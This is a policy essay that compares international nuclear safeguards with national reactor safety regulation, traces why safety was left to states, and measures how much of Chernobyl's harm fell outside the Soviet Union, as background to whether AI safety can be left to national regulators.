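# Nuclear accidents, nuclear diversion, and whether AI safety can be left to national regulators

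## What nuclear safeguards and nuclear safety regulation each do

Civil nuclear power is subject to two separate systems of control. Nuclear safeguards are the international accounting and inspection system that detects diversion, the taking of nuclear material from declared peaceful use for weapons or unknown purposes. Nuclear safety regulation aims to prevent accidents at nuclear installations and limit their harm, and each state regulates its own plants. An international safeguards inspector can count a reactor's fuel but has no authority to rule on whether its cooling pumps are good enough.

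This division treats diversion as an international matter and accidents as a national one. A common defence is that a state that secretly builds a bomb threatens every other state, whereas a reactor accident mostly harms the state that runs the reactor, which therefore has reason enough to prevent one. The question is whether the historical record supports this defence, and whether the same reasoning would justify leaving AI safety to national regulators when some AI failures might reach every country and be irreversible.

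Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Training such a system produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which people can copy like any other file. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals or uses methods its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna whose founding statute came into force in 1957, works on both safeguards and safety, but its powers in the two areas are very unequal. Most of its inspection rights rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1970. As the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022) explains, that treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all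 nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such duty, but each has volunteered some civil facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists them as the three states where safeguards cover only specified items. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

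### A batch of fuel under safeguards

A large power reactor takes on roughly twenty tonnes of uranium fuel at one refuelling. To make that fuel, an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope most reactors run on, from about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to perhaps 4.5 per cent. A fabrication plant then presses the uranium into pellets, seals them in metal tubes and bundles the tubes into about forty fuel assemblies.

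Full safeguards start when uranium is pure enough for enrichment or fuel-making, not when it is mined, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). From that point the state, not the company that owns the material, must declare what material it has, where it is and every significant movement. The state must also provide the layout of each plant, beginning as soon as it decides to build one, so that inspectors can work out in advance where material could be diverted. The IAEA's guide on *Provision of Information to the IAEA* describes these declarations as the basis of the agency's verification, and the inspectors' later work is primarily to check them.

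At the fabrication plant that test resembles a stocktaking. Uranium there is powder and loose pellets, some of it stuck in pipes and filters, and nobody can simply count it. Accountants therefore compute the "material unaccounted for":

MUF = (B + X − Y) − E

B is the measured stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and E is the measured stock at the end. Suppose a plant begins with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 300 and ships 290, so its books show 110 tonnes. If the measured stock at the end is 109.95 tonnes, 50 kilograms are unaccounted for, and the inspectors must judge whether measurement error explains the gap.

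How much a gap matters depends on its size relative to the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, which must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The missing 50 kilograms in the example contain only 2.25 kilograms of uranium-235, so they would not by themselves cause much alarm. By contrast, a plant that separated eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within one per cent would have an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

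The reactor also changes the kind and number of significant quantities in the batch. The twenty tonnes of fresh fuel contain 900 kilograms of uranium-235, or twelve significant quantities, which would still need enrichment. In the reactor, some of the other uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Spent fuel from an ordinary water-cooled reactor is about one per cent plutonium, so the spent batch contains some 200 kilograms of plutonium, or twenty-five significant quantities. Two spent assemblies would contain enough for one significant quantity. A state would need a chemical separation plant to extract the plutonium from the intensely radioactive fuel, but it would no longer need to enrich anything.

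The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms of plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, argues that it is an important mistake to treat this as the smallest amount that will make a bomb, as people often do. The United States Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms. If 4 kilograms can suffice, a state could take enough for a weapon while staying under the IAEA's threshold. The IAEA's figure is partly a technical estimate, but budget limits also keep it at 8 kilograms. Moore explains that halving it would mean inspecting about twice as often, and member states already give the IAEA too little money.

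Safeguards are also meant to detect diversion quickly. The standard safeguards agreement aims at the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", as quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. How quickly diversion must be detected depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else, and they exclude time for transport and final assembly.

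Inspectors therefore visit separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium far more often than fresh reactor fuel. In a July 2025 letter, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. Converting the metal into weapon parts takes less time than that. A well-prepared state might finish the parts before inspectors detected the loss, so even a system that meets its own targets provides only limited early warning.

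Once the uranium is inside fuel assemblies, the inspectors' work becomes simpler. They count the assemblies, check serial numbers against the records and test a sample with radiation detectors, because a state might have swapped real assemblies for dummies. The glossary also lists falsifying records and borrowing material from another plant during a visit as concealment methods. Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal across a closed reactor shows the next inspector whether someone has opened it, though it can't prevent them from doing so. Cameras record any removal of spent fuel from the cooling pond.

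All of this concerns material that the state has declared. In the early 1990s, the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a state under safeguards, exposed the weakness of that approach. The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of selected member states, then confirmed that inspectors may check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1997 the Board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site and lets them take environmental samples elsewhere. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports that 131 states without nuclear weapons had brought such a protocol into force by June 2021. For a state without one, the IAEA's assurance covers only the declared material.

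If the numbers do not add up, or a plant manager refuses to let an inspector in, the IAEA takes the matter to the government, which alone is answerable under the agreement. If doubts persist, the Director General reports them to the Board. The Board can call on the state to fix the problem, cut off technical help, and recommend that the General Conference, in which all member states sit, suspend the state's membership privileges. It can also report the state to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. By 2021 the IAEA had reported six states to the Council: North Korea, Iraq, Iran, Libya, Romania and Syria. It reported Romania and Libya only "for information", because both governments had come forward themselves.

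The IAEA cannot force a state to admit its inspectors at any stage. According to a statement to the IAEA's Board (2025), inspectors returned to many of the undamaged Iranian nuclear facilities after the military attacks of June 2025, but in November the Director General was still urging Iran to give access to the damaged ones and to its stocks of enriched uranium. Through safeguards, the IAEA can tell other states that something is wrong, or that it can no longer confirm that nothing is wrong, but stopping the inspected state is up to them.

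### The same batch under safety regulation

The reactor core could melt even if all twenty tonnes were present, sealed and correctly counted. The risk of a meltdown is the concern of a national regulator, the state body that licenses and inspects a dangerous activity and can stop it.

The basic instrument of safety regulation is the licence, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, borrowing from a law dictionary, describes as "formal authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful". A batch of uranium normally passes through a series of licensed activities: enrichment, fabrication, transport, use in a reactor, and storage as spent fuel. Regulators review more hazardous activities more closely, so a truckload of natural uranium gets a much lighter review than a power station. National law governs these licences, and no international body can grant one.

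To get a reactor licence, the operator has to make a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the plant is safe enough to run. Its core is usually a long document called the safety analysis report. The operator has to show that several independent barriers separate the fuel from the outside world, that vital equipment has backups, preferably of a different type, and that any part that fails does so in a safe position. It also has to assess whether an earthquake or flood could overwhelm the plant, and how many people live near enough to be affected by an accident. Finally, it must show that it has the money, trained staff and organisation to run the plant properly.

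The regulator checks the safety case against national standards, often with help from outside experts. In many countries it does this twice, before construction and again before operation. In some countries, a minister or the whole government signs the licence on the regulator's advice.

Approval comes with conditions, some of which apply directly to the batch of fuel. They may cap the reactor's temperature and heat output, and the fuel's burnup, which is the energy the operator may draw from each tonne before removing it. They may also require regular maintenance and reports of anything unusual. After approval, most countries with nuclear power still review each plant about every ten years, and an operator generally has to fix any flaw found in the safety concept. Operators are expected to make improvements beyond the original standard only where these are reasonable. Many have added filters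 that clean the gas vented from a reactor building in an emergency, but nobody expects them to install a core catcher, a structure that holds molten fuel, under an existing reactor.

A national safety inspector has wider access than an international safeguards inspector. Under the usual safeguards agreement, the IAEA's routine inspections cover only strategic points it has agreed with the state in advance. A safety inspector should be able to arrive unannounced at any hour, enter any room, read any document and question anyone on the staff. Some countries station two or three inspectors permanently at each plant. Others move inspectors between plants, partly to spread lessons from one to another. Resident inspectors know their plant well, but they live in the same town as the people they inspect, so regulators need rules to keep this from making them lenient.

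A regulator whose inspectors find a breach can typically issue a warning, order changes, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the licence, after which running the reactor is unlawful. The regulator needs cause to withdraw a licence, and the operator should be able to appeal. These rules are much the same from country to country, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency finds large differences in how strong enforcement is and how easily a regulator can act.

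A safety regulator also examines an operator that is subject to the state's law, while safeguards inspectors examine the state itself. This gives the boundary between the two systems a second justification, which does not depend on where the harm falls. A government that wanted a bomb could order its own regulator to ignore diversion, whereas no government wants a meltdown. But a government may want cheap electricity or own the reactor, and to that extent the case for trusting it with safety is weaker.

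The IAEA has far less authority over safety. It publishes standards on the siting, design and operation of reactors, on waste and on transport. These are not binding in themselves, but many states build them into their own rules. Russian law, for example, requires the regulator to take international recommendations into account. The IAEA also sends teams of experts to review a plant or a regulator, but only when the state agrees. It once had somewhat more authority. Its statute let it inspect the safety of projects it assisted, but in 1976 its Board replaced those routine inspections with advisory missions, as Fischer recounts in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). Treaties of 1986 and 1994 gave states duties to warn, assist and report to one another, but did not create an international safety inspectorate. If an IAEA team found a reactor in dangerous condition today,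 it could tell the government and recommend repairs, but only the government or its regulator could order the reactor to shut down.

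## Why reactor safety was left to national governments

The IAEA's founders wanted one organisation to check for both diversion of nuclear material and safety hazards. Its member states undid that arrangement in steps between 1959 and 1976, which left safeguards international and safety regulation national. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses the IAEA and other cases as possible models for governing AI, and finds that none of the others divides authority between international and national bodies as clearly.

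### The joint mandate and how it came apart

Under its statute, the IAEA could require any project under its safeguards to follow its health and safety rules, and its inspectors were to determine whether the state had complied. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the founders thought most countries would obtain nuclear fuel and equipment through the agency, with mandatory safety standards attached to each deal. If they had been right, Fischer argues, those standards would have become legally binding in much of the industrial world as well as in developing countries. Instead, suppliers such as the United States, Canada and Britain sold directly to their customers. As the IAEA Bulletin (1995) notes, a government could still invite the IAEA to apply its safety standards to the country's own nuclear work, but it did not have to.

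In 1957 the commission that prepared the IAEA's first programme suggested combining safety inspections with inspections for diversion where possible, simply for convenience. *The Agency's Safeguards* (IAEA, 1959), a set of draft rules the Director General sent to the Board of Governors, shows how a combined system would have worked. A state receiving a reactor through the IAEA would have submitted the design for approval, and the IAEA would have checked that it met health and safety standards and that inspectors could keep track of the nuclear material. The state would then have needed the IAEA's approval of its safety procedures for each operation involving that material before beginning work, a requirement close to an international licence.

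The safety rules in this draft could apply to far smaller amounts of material than the diversion rules, because a quantity much too small for a bomb can still injure people. Safeguards against diversion began at one tonne of natural uranium or thorium, or 100 grams of the isotopes that can sustain a chain reaction. Regular inspections would have started only at these thresholds.

In September 1959 the IAEA's Board provisionally approved principles that dealt only with diversion. The following February, experts from seven states, chaired by Gunnar Randers, the head of Norway's atomic energy institute, rewrote the detailed procedures in eleven meetings over six days. Under their version, IAEA's *The Agency's Functions Under Articles III.5 and 6 and XII* (1960), the IAEA would judge a design only on whether it served no military purpose and allowed effective safeguards, and no longer on whether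 the reactor was safe.

In March 1960 the Board adopted separate health and safety measures, which allowed at most two safety inspections a year of any operation the IAEA assisted. The IAEA never formally appointed a safety inspector, and staff from its health and safety division seem to have made only a few visits in the early 1960s. Fischer dates the complete separation of safety and diversion inspections to 1961, when the Board also gave final approval to the diversion rules.

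We can only infer the Board's motive from its other disputes. In a briefing to American embassies, *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960), the State Department described the 1959 draft as long and complex, with features that several members, including the United States, could not accept, but it did not list those features. The Soviet bloc attacked the later drafts too, calling them onerous and discriminatory against countries without their own nuclear industries, and India made much the same argument. Fischer adds that many governments were shocked at the idea of admitting foreign inspectors to their most advanced laboratories and worried about espionage. The rules for inspectors that the Board approved in 1961 required at least a week's notice of a normal visit and let a government refuse any inspector it disliked.

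Safety was probably dropped mainly because safeguards were having trouble getting through the Board, and leaving safety out made the text shorter and less intrusive. The working group and the State Department recorded objections about thresholds, fairness and trade, and none was based on how far the harm from an accident might spread.

By 1974 electricity companies were ordering 25 to 35 nuclear plants a year, many of them the first in their country. The IAEA considered setting up a standing team of experts to examine each project submitted to it, but chose instead to write codes and guides that states could apply themselves. Its Board decided that these would be recommendations. Some Western European experts still objected because they suspected a scheme to hold back the French and German nuclear industries by imposing American standards. Fischer calls this suspicion unfounded.

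The 1976 decision to replace routine safety inspections with advisory missions had limited practical effect because there were few inspections to replace. But it settled the principle that a state could have "considerable latitude" in applying its safety system once the IAEA had found that system adequate. The IAEA's own standards remained obligatory for projects it assisted, but the new rules included no way to check whether those projects complied.

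In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The IAEA's Board agreed to expand the agency's safety work, provided that voluntary contributions paid for the first year. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain repeated that national authorities were ultimately responsible for safety. The Director General recommended binding treaties on accident warning and assistance, but the Board decided that guidelines were enough. The United States had strong reservations about such treaties because it, too, regarded safety as primarily a national matter.

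Reactor safety was also left to governments for a commercial reason, which they mentioned less often. The IAEA had long wanted a worldwide system for reporting faults and accidents at power plants. The idea met resistance, apparently because companies considered the information confidential, and a published record might have shown that one manufacturer's reactors failed more often than another's. Governments set up such a system in the early 1980s, but participation was voluntary.

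### What Chernobyl changed

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Nine days later, the G7 leaders, meeting in Tokyo, issued their *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986). They declared that maintaining nuclear safety "is an international responsibility" for each country, and in the same sentence gave each country "full responsibility" for the design, manufacture, operation and maintenance of its own installations.

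These two claims are compatible if an international responsibility is a duty that a state owes to others without giving them a right to check its compliance. That seems to be what the leaders meant. The one treaty they asked for would commit states to report accidents and exchange information. They criticized the Soviet Union for failing to provide information, but did not mention the design of its reactor. They also declared that each of their own countries met exacting standards, which gave little reason for outside inspection.

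That year the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for "the creation of an international regime" for the safe development of nuclear energy, and President Reagan spoke of the need for a collective international focus on safety, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). Gorbachev's call was a change for Moscow, because earlier Soviet governments had kept international inspectors out altogether. But in September 1986 a special session of the IAEA's General Conference agreed by consensus that "each country is responsible for ensuring the highest level of safety". The IAEA was to encourage and facilitate cooperation, and the two treaties the session approved dealt only with warning and assistance.

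The idea of a broader regime returned in September 1991, at an IAEA conference on nuclear safety in Vienna. The conference's president, the German environment minister Klaus Töpfer, proposed an international safety convention and called for a regime that would include agreed safety principles, methods of verification and peer review. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, strongly supported the proposal. IAEA staff had been asking for a safety convention since the 1960s. The conference was more cautious in its findings, recognising only the "potential value" of moving step by step towards a framework convention.

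Government experts began drafting a treaty in 1992 and soon dropped verification by inspectors. They started from the premise that regulating safety was a national responsibility. They also left out the IAEA's safety codes because they feared that a treaty would freeze standards that were likely to change. The result was an incentive convention, a treaty that relies on reporting and peer pressure, without inspection or penalties.

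### Twenty-four governments in 1993

During the drafting, the United States General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, interviewed representatives of 24 IAEA member states. Eighteen of those states operated 87 per cent of the world's civil nuclear power plants. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993), which reports the results, is the best record of governments' actual objections to international control.

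Twenty-one of the 24 countries wanted a convention based on general principles, and opposed both binding technical standards and giving an international body the power to enforce the convention. All but one of them had reactors running or under construction.

The remaining three disagreed on both points. They wanted an international regulatory body and binding standards, which would create firm obligations and allow others to measure progress. Two also favoured mandatory international inspections, possibly by the IAEA. None of the three had nuclear power plants, but all neighboured countries that did. GAO did not name them, but they must have been three of Austria, Ireland, Italy and Portugal, the only ones of the 24 states that were neither operating nor building reactors at the time.

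The governments split differently over which facilities to cover. Sixteen wanted the convention to extend beyond power reactors, most often to radioactive waste. Seven, including the United States, wanted it limited to power reactors, and one had no final position. Those who wanted a wider treaty argued that a nuclear accident is dangerous whatever its source. Even if all three neighbours were among the sixteen, at least thirteen governments that rejected outside enforcement wanted the treaty to cover more of the nuclear industry. They seem to have accepted that these dangers were a proper subject for international law and to have objected only to enforcement by an outside body.

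Several governments that opposed binding standards were still willing to use standards as a benchmark when states reviewed one another's reports. The United States was among those that opposed even this, arguing in part that good review depends on experience of running reactors. The drafters had not settled the matter by their January 1993 meeting.

### How well the reasons hold up

The 21 governments that opposed an international regulator gave sovereignty as their main reason, but sovereignty alone does not explain much, because states had already given up some of it to guard against diversion. In the 1960s the United States began insisting that IAEA inspectors replace American ones in the countries it supplied. All of those countries except Japan objected strenuously at first. On Fischer's account, they gave way because they still depended on American nuclear supplies. The Soviet Union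 had opposed safeguards for years but reversed its position in 1963, and Fischer thinks the underlying cause was concern about West Germany's nuclear programme. Powerful states could overcome objections about sovereignty when they were frightened enough of another country's bomb, but nobody applied comparable pressure over the safety of another country's reactors.

A better argument for national control is that responsibility should be undivided. Suppose the 1959 rules had come into force, the IAEA had approved a reactor's design and safety procedures, and the reactor had later melted down. The operator, the government and the IAEA could each have blamed the others. A single regulator that knows the plant and can shut it down immediately avoids this problem. This is a reason to leave the power to license and shut down reactors with the national regulator, but a much weaker reason to stop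 anyone else from inspecting them.

Another reason is that reactors stay in one place. Binding international rules on safety at sea and in the air existed long before Chernobyl, but nuclear plants had none. Three IAEA lawyers writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume find this unsurprising, since a plant remains in the jurisdiction of one state. This is a plausible explanation of the history, because an aircraft that lands in five countries needs rules that all five accept, whereas a reactor never has to satisfy two regulators at once. But it is a poor justification for leaving safety to national governments. International inspectors visit enrichment plants, which do not move either, and a neighbouring country cares more about whether radioactive material moves than about whether the reactor does. The same lawyers write that after Chernobyl the international community no longer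 regarded the safety of nuclear plants as strictly a national concern.

An official of the American energy department told GAO that reactor designs were too diverse for one set of detailed standards. This diversity does count against detailed standards for equipment. Many older Soviet-designed reactors had no structure to contain a radioactive release, and a binding rule that required one would in effect have ordered their closure or an enormous rebuilding programme. Common rules about regulators are easier to write. When the IAEA surveyed its members in 1987, replies from 47 states showed that their regulatory bodies generally matched its recommendations. Diversity is hardly an objection to an international inspectorate, because an inspector could judge each plant against its own safety case, as national regulators do when their country has several types of reactor.

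The American government also feared that common standards would sink to the lowest level and require less than many national programmes already did. In the 1970s, some European experts had feared the opposite, that common standards would be American ones. Two of the three neighbouring states rejected the American argument. They said that Western plants already exceeded the proposed standards, and that the point was to bring the dangerous reactors up to a minimum. This seems a good answer, since a minimum standard does not prevent any state from demanding more. It would fail only if operators could get stricter national rules relaxed by arguing that anything above the treaty's minimum was excessive. That could happen, but it is a reason to word the treaty carefully rather than to have no standards.

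Several governments told GAO that a treaty with enforcement would discourage the countries with the most worrying reactors from joining, and this was the hardest argument to answer. In 1993 the reactors that caused most concern were the older Soviet designs in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Many lacked both containment and emergency core cooling systems, and many were in countries without an effective regulator. The threat that these countries would stay out was credible because they depended on nuclear power. Lithuania, for example, got more than 80 per cent of its electricity from Chernobyl-type reactors, and a strict treaty would not have made those reactors any safer if Lithuania had stayed out of it.

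But a treaty loose enough for everyone to sign might not have made reactors safer either. Officials from a few countries told GAO that the convention would not improve safety unless it set out procedures for dealing with existing problem reactors, including deadlines for upgrading them. The director of the IAEA's nuclear safety division said that opponents of nuclear power could easily consider the convention weak, and the deputy director called it technically flawed unless it addressed those reactors. Both sides had a point, but the argument that strict terms would deter countries from signing depended on conditions in 1993, when the countries with the worst reactors had little reason to accept such terms. That argument would lose its force if other states could offer those countries something in return for accepting, or withhold something if they refused.

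### How much rested on accidents being local

GAO concluded that the member states seemed to agree that safety was an international responsibility, because radiation from an accident could cross borders. Finland and Sweden, which both ran reactors and had received fallout from Chernobyl, were still among the 21 states that opposed an international regulator. The reasons GAO recorded do not include the common defence of national control, that accidents are mostly local.

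Governments split over international control according to whether they had reactors. A state with reactors would gain a check on its neighbours' plants but would have to accept the same check on its own, while a state without reactors would gain the check and give up nothing. Exposure to foreign accidents did not, by itself, make governments want international control.

Before Chernobyl, governments seem to have assumed that serious accidents would not happen, so it is unclear whether they also relied on accidents having only local effects. In 1970 the IAEA and the American atomic energy authorities held a large symposium, which concluded that nuclear plants gave the public a trivial dose of radiation compared with natural sources. Fischer sees complacency in this conclusion, which was about plants in normal operation. People who lived close to a border were more worried. The citizens of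 Copenhagen complained repeatedly about the Barsebäck plant, twenty kilometres away in Sweden.

Three Mile Island did fit the view that a reactor accident mainly harms the country where it happens. No significant radiation escaped the plant's containment, and the financial damage fell heavily on its owner and the American nuclear industry. As defenders of national control would expect, Fischer reports that the nuclear establishments of North America, most of Europe and Japan took the lessons seriously because they knew that a similar accident at home could end their own industries.

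Leaving reactor safety to the national government did not work in the Soviet Union. Accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and at Chernobyl's first reactor in 1982 had revealed major weaknesses in the type of reactor that exploded in 1986. The authorities knew about the design defects and did little or nothing to correct them, even though Soviet citizens lived closest to the danger. The home share of an accident is the fraction of its total harm that falls on the state regulating the activity. The Soviet case shows that expecting a large home share doesn't guarantee that a state will take care, at least where the people at risk cannot find out about the danger or remove the officials responsible.

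The locality argument does not explain why governments also left protection against nuclear theft to individual states, since stolen plutonium could threaten a city in any country. At first, governments regarded theft as a matter for their own security authorities. When the IAEA's staff asked in the late 1960s what the organisation might do about it, some Western European delegations replied that it was none of the IAEA's business. A treaty eventually followed, opening for signature in 1980, but it was mainly about protecting material in transit between countries. National control seems to have been the default for nearly everything, whether or not the harm was local, and diversion became the exception because powerful states insisted on it.

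The belief that accidents were local may still have mattered indirectly. As long as governments thought a reactor accident would be another country's problem, no major supplier had much reason to require international safety inspections as a condition of sale, the way the United States required safeguards. That would explain why so few states demanded international control, even though hardly any state gave the belief as a reason for refusing it. In GAO's interviews, the only countries that demanded it were three that had no reactors and no nuclear supplies to withhold.

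## How much of Chernobyl's harm fell abroad

The common defence of national control over reactor safety assumes that most of the harm from a reactor accident falls on the state that runs the reactor. Chernobyl is the best test of that claim, because it was the worst civil nuclear accident and scientists have measured its fallout all over Europe. *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), by the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), is the fullest account and reviews twenty years of measurements and medical studies. By its figures, the Soviet Union bore between just under half and practically all of the harm, depending on the kind of harm counted.

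### Where the wind and rain took the fallout

The wrecked reactor released radioactive material for about ten days. The first plumes moved west, but the wind shifted to the north-west on 27 April and to the east on 28 April, and later plumes drifted south over Ukraine. Malone writes in *The Chernobyl Accident*, a 1987 legal study that draws on press reports from the time, that the cloud passed over Norway, Finland and Sweden on 28 April and reached central Europe in early May. By 6 May small amounts of radioactive material had reached the United States.

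How far the material travelled depended largely on particle size. Heavy fuel fragments fell within a few tens of kilometres, along with most of the plutonium and strontium. Iodine travelled partly as a gas, and caesium condensed onto particles less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, which could drift for thousands of kilometres.

Iodine and caesium did most of the harm to the public. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days. It settled on pasture, passed into cows' milk within about a day, and collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank the milk. Caesium-137 takes thirty years to lose half its radioactivity. It stays mostly in the topsoil, where it irradiates people and gets into their food.

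Rain brought down much of this material, so the fallout was patchy. Large areas around Kaluga, Tula and Orel in Russia, 500 kilometres from the reactor, were contaminated because it rained there on 28 and 29 April while the cloud was passing. Some villages on the border between Belarus and Russia, 200 kilometres from Chernobyl, received as much caesium as places next to the plant.

More than half of the caesium-137 released at Chernobyl fell outside the Soviet Union, in other countries or at sea. The reactor released about 85 petabecquerels, of which roughly 40 fell on the Soviet Union. (One petabecquerel is a million billion atomic decays per second.) National figures are less certain. *Cancer incidence in northern Sweden* puts Sweden's share at about 5 per cent of the release, while UNSCEAR's average for Swedish soil implies about half that.

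Heavy contamination was much more concentrated in the Soviet Union. The Soviet authorities classed land as contaminated if it held more than 37,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre. About 150,000 square kilometres of the Soviet Union exceeded that level, compared with 45,000 in the rest of Europe, so 77 per cent of the contaminated land was Soviet. Levels abroad also reached no more than about 200,000 becquerels per square metre, whereas the worst Soviet villages had five million.

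### Deaths, evacuations and thyroid cancer

Chernobyl caused no radiation sickness, early deaths or relocations abroad. Among plant staff and emergency workers, 134 people developed radiation sickness, and 28 of them died of it within four months. Two other workers died of injuries in the immediate aftermath. No member of the public developed radiation sickness. The Soviet authorities evacuated 115,000 people in 1986, and another 220,000 had to resettle later, all of them from Belarus, Russia and Ukraine.

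Most of the cancers that doctors could connect with the accident were also within what was then the Soviet Union. UNSCEAR, the UN's committee on radiation, counted 6,848 people in Belarus, Ukraine and the four worst-hit regions of Russia who had been under 18 at the time and developed thyroid cancer between 1991 and 2005. Treatment usually works, and fifteen of them had died of the disease by 2005. UN News' *One in four thyroid cancer cases registered near Chernobyl site* gives the committee's later estimate of about 20,000 cases by 2015, of which radiation probably caused a quarter, or some 5,000. For Europe as a whole, Cardis, Krewski and colleagues (2018), in *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, found no rise in cancer that they could clearly attribute to the accident, apart from thyroid cancer in the most contaminated regions.

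Both the fallout and the speed of governments' responses help explain why thyroid cancer was so concentrated in the Soviet Union. *Radiation exposure to the population of Europe following the Chernobyl accident*, by Drozdovitch and colleagues, estimates that one-year-olds received an average thyroid dose of about 0.01 milligrays in Portugal and 750 in the Gomel region of Belarus. (A gray measures the radiation energy that a kilogram of tissue absorbs.) UNSCEAR took most of its estimates for other countries from this work. Governments could do a good deal to limit radioactive iodine in milk, and some acted faster than others.

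Many European countries took fresh milk off the market or changed how farmers fed their animals. On 29 April, Poland began handing out stable iodine, which keeps the thyroid from taking up radioactive iodine, and about 18 million people received it. Polish researchers calculated that a dose taken that day would have cut exposure by 40 per cent, although measurements on 578 people in Warsaw showed no statistically clear benefit. Northern Europe was also lucky that its cows were still indoors.

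In the Soviet Union, advice about milk came late, particularly for families who kept a cow or two. In Pripyat, the town next to the reactor, medical staff did give out iodine tablets promptly, which reduced the thyroid dose from radioactive iodine to about a fifth. So some of the Soviet thyroid cancers resulted from a poor emergency response. A high share of harm at home can therefore reflect better protection in other countries as well as how local the accident was.

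### The dose that nobody could see

Most people in Europe received a radiation dose from Chernobyl too small for any doctor to detect its effects. Doses are usually measured in sieverts, which adjust the absorbed energy for the damage it is likely to do. Between 1986 and 2005, the 98 million people of Belarus, Ukraine and the affected Russian regions received an average of 1.3 millisieverts each from the accident, and 500 million other Europeans received about 0.3. Over the same period, everyone received around 50 millisieverts from natural radiation. A single CT scan gives about 10.

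Average doses in some foreign countries were similar to the average in Ukraine, where the reactor stood. UNSCEAR puts Finland's average at 1.36 millisieverts and Ukraine's at 1.2. Austria and Slovenia each averaged 0.98. But Ukraine's average includes some very high local doses, and people who lived on contaminated Soviet land received about 9 millisieverts on average.

A small dose to a great many people can add up to a large total. Radiation scientists calculate this total as the collective dose:

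collective dose = average dose × number of people exposed

In the rest of Europe, about 500 million people received an average of 0.26 millisieverts each, for a collective dose of about 130,000 person-sieverts. The figure for the three Soviet republics is 125,000, so at first sight the foreign total was larger.

That comparison needs two corrections. UNSCEAR lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Moldova among the foreign countries, although all four belonged to the Soviet Union in 1986. Moving them shifts about 6,000 person-sieverts from the foreign total to the Soviet one. The Soviet total should also include the evacuees, who received 3,600 person-sieverts, and the 530,000 people who worked on the clean-up, who received about 61,000. The resulting home shares are as follows.

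| Measure of harm or exposure | Soviet Union | Elsewhere | Home share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from radiation sickness | 28 | 0 | 100% |
| People evacuated or resettled | 335,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Thyroid cancers attributed to radiation | about 5,000 | none detected | close to 100% |
| Land above the contamination threshold (km²) | 150,000 | 45,000 | 77% |
| Collective thyroid dose, public (person-grays) | 1.7 million | 0.6 million | 74% |
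| Collective whole-body dose, with clean-up workers (person-sieverts) | 196,000 | 124,000 | 61% |
| Collective whole-body dose, public only (person-sieverts) | 134,000 | 124,000 | 52% |
| Caesium-137 deposited (petabecquerels) | 40 | 45 | 47% |

Among the general public, then, the collective dose abroad came close to the dose at home. The foreign figure is probably too high, though. For most countries, researchers estimated what people had eaten by using food samples that tended to come from badly affected areas, and they usually ignored imports from other continents. When scientists checked this method in a contaminated part of Russia, it overstated the dose from food by a factor of two to three. If the true collective dose abroad was half the published figure, the home share including clean-up workers would rise from 61 to 76 per cent. Some of the workers' recorded doses were probably too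 high as well, and correcting them would lower the home share.

Whether collective dose is a good measure of harm depends on how small doses affect cancer risk, which is unsettled. Regulators generally assume that the risk rises in a straight line from zero, so that a thousand people receiving one millisievert each will suffer as many extra cancers as ten people receiving a hundred each. If that is right, the number of extra cancers is roughly proportional to the collective dose, and the home share of the cancers is the same as the home share of the dose.

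If cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at low doses, around 40 per cent of the eventual cancers would occur outside the Soviet Union, excluding thyroid cancer, which depends on a different dose. If radiation does no harm below some threshold, nearly all the harm to health occurred in the Soviet Union. A few scientists think small doses are more harmful than a proportional relationship implies, which would make the foreign share larger.

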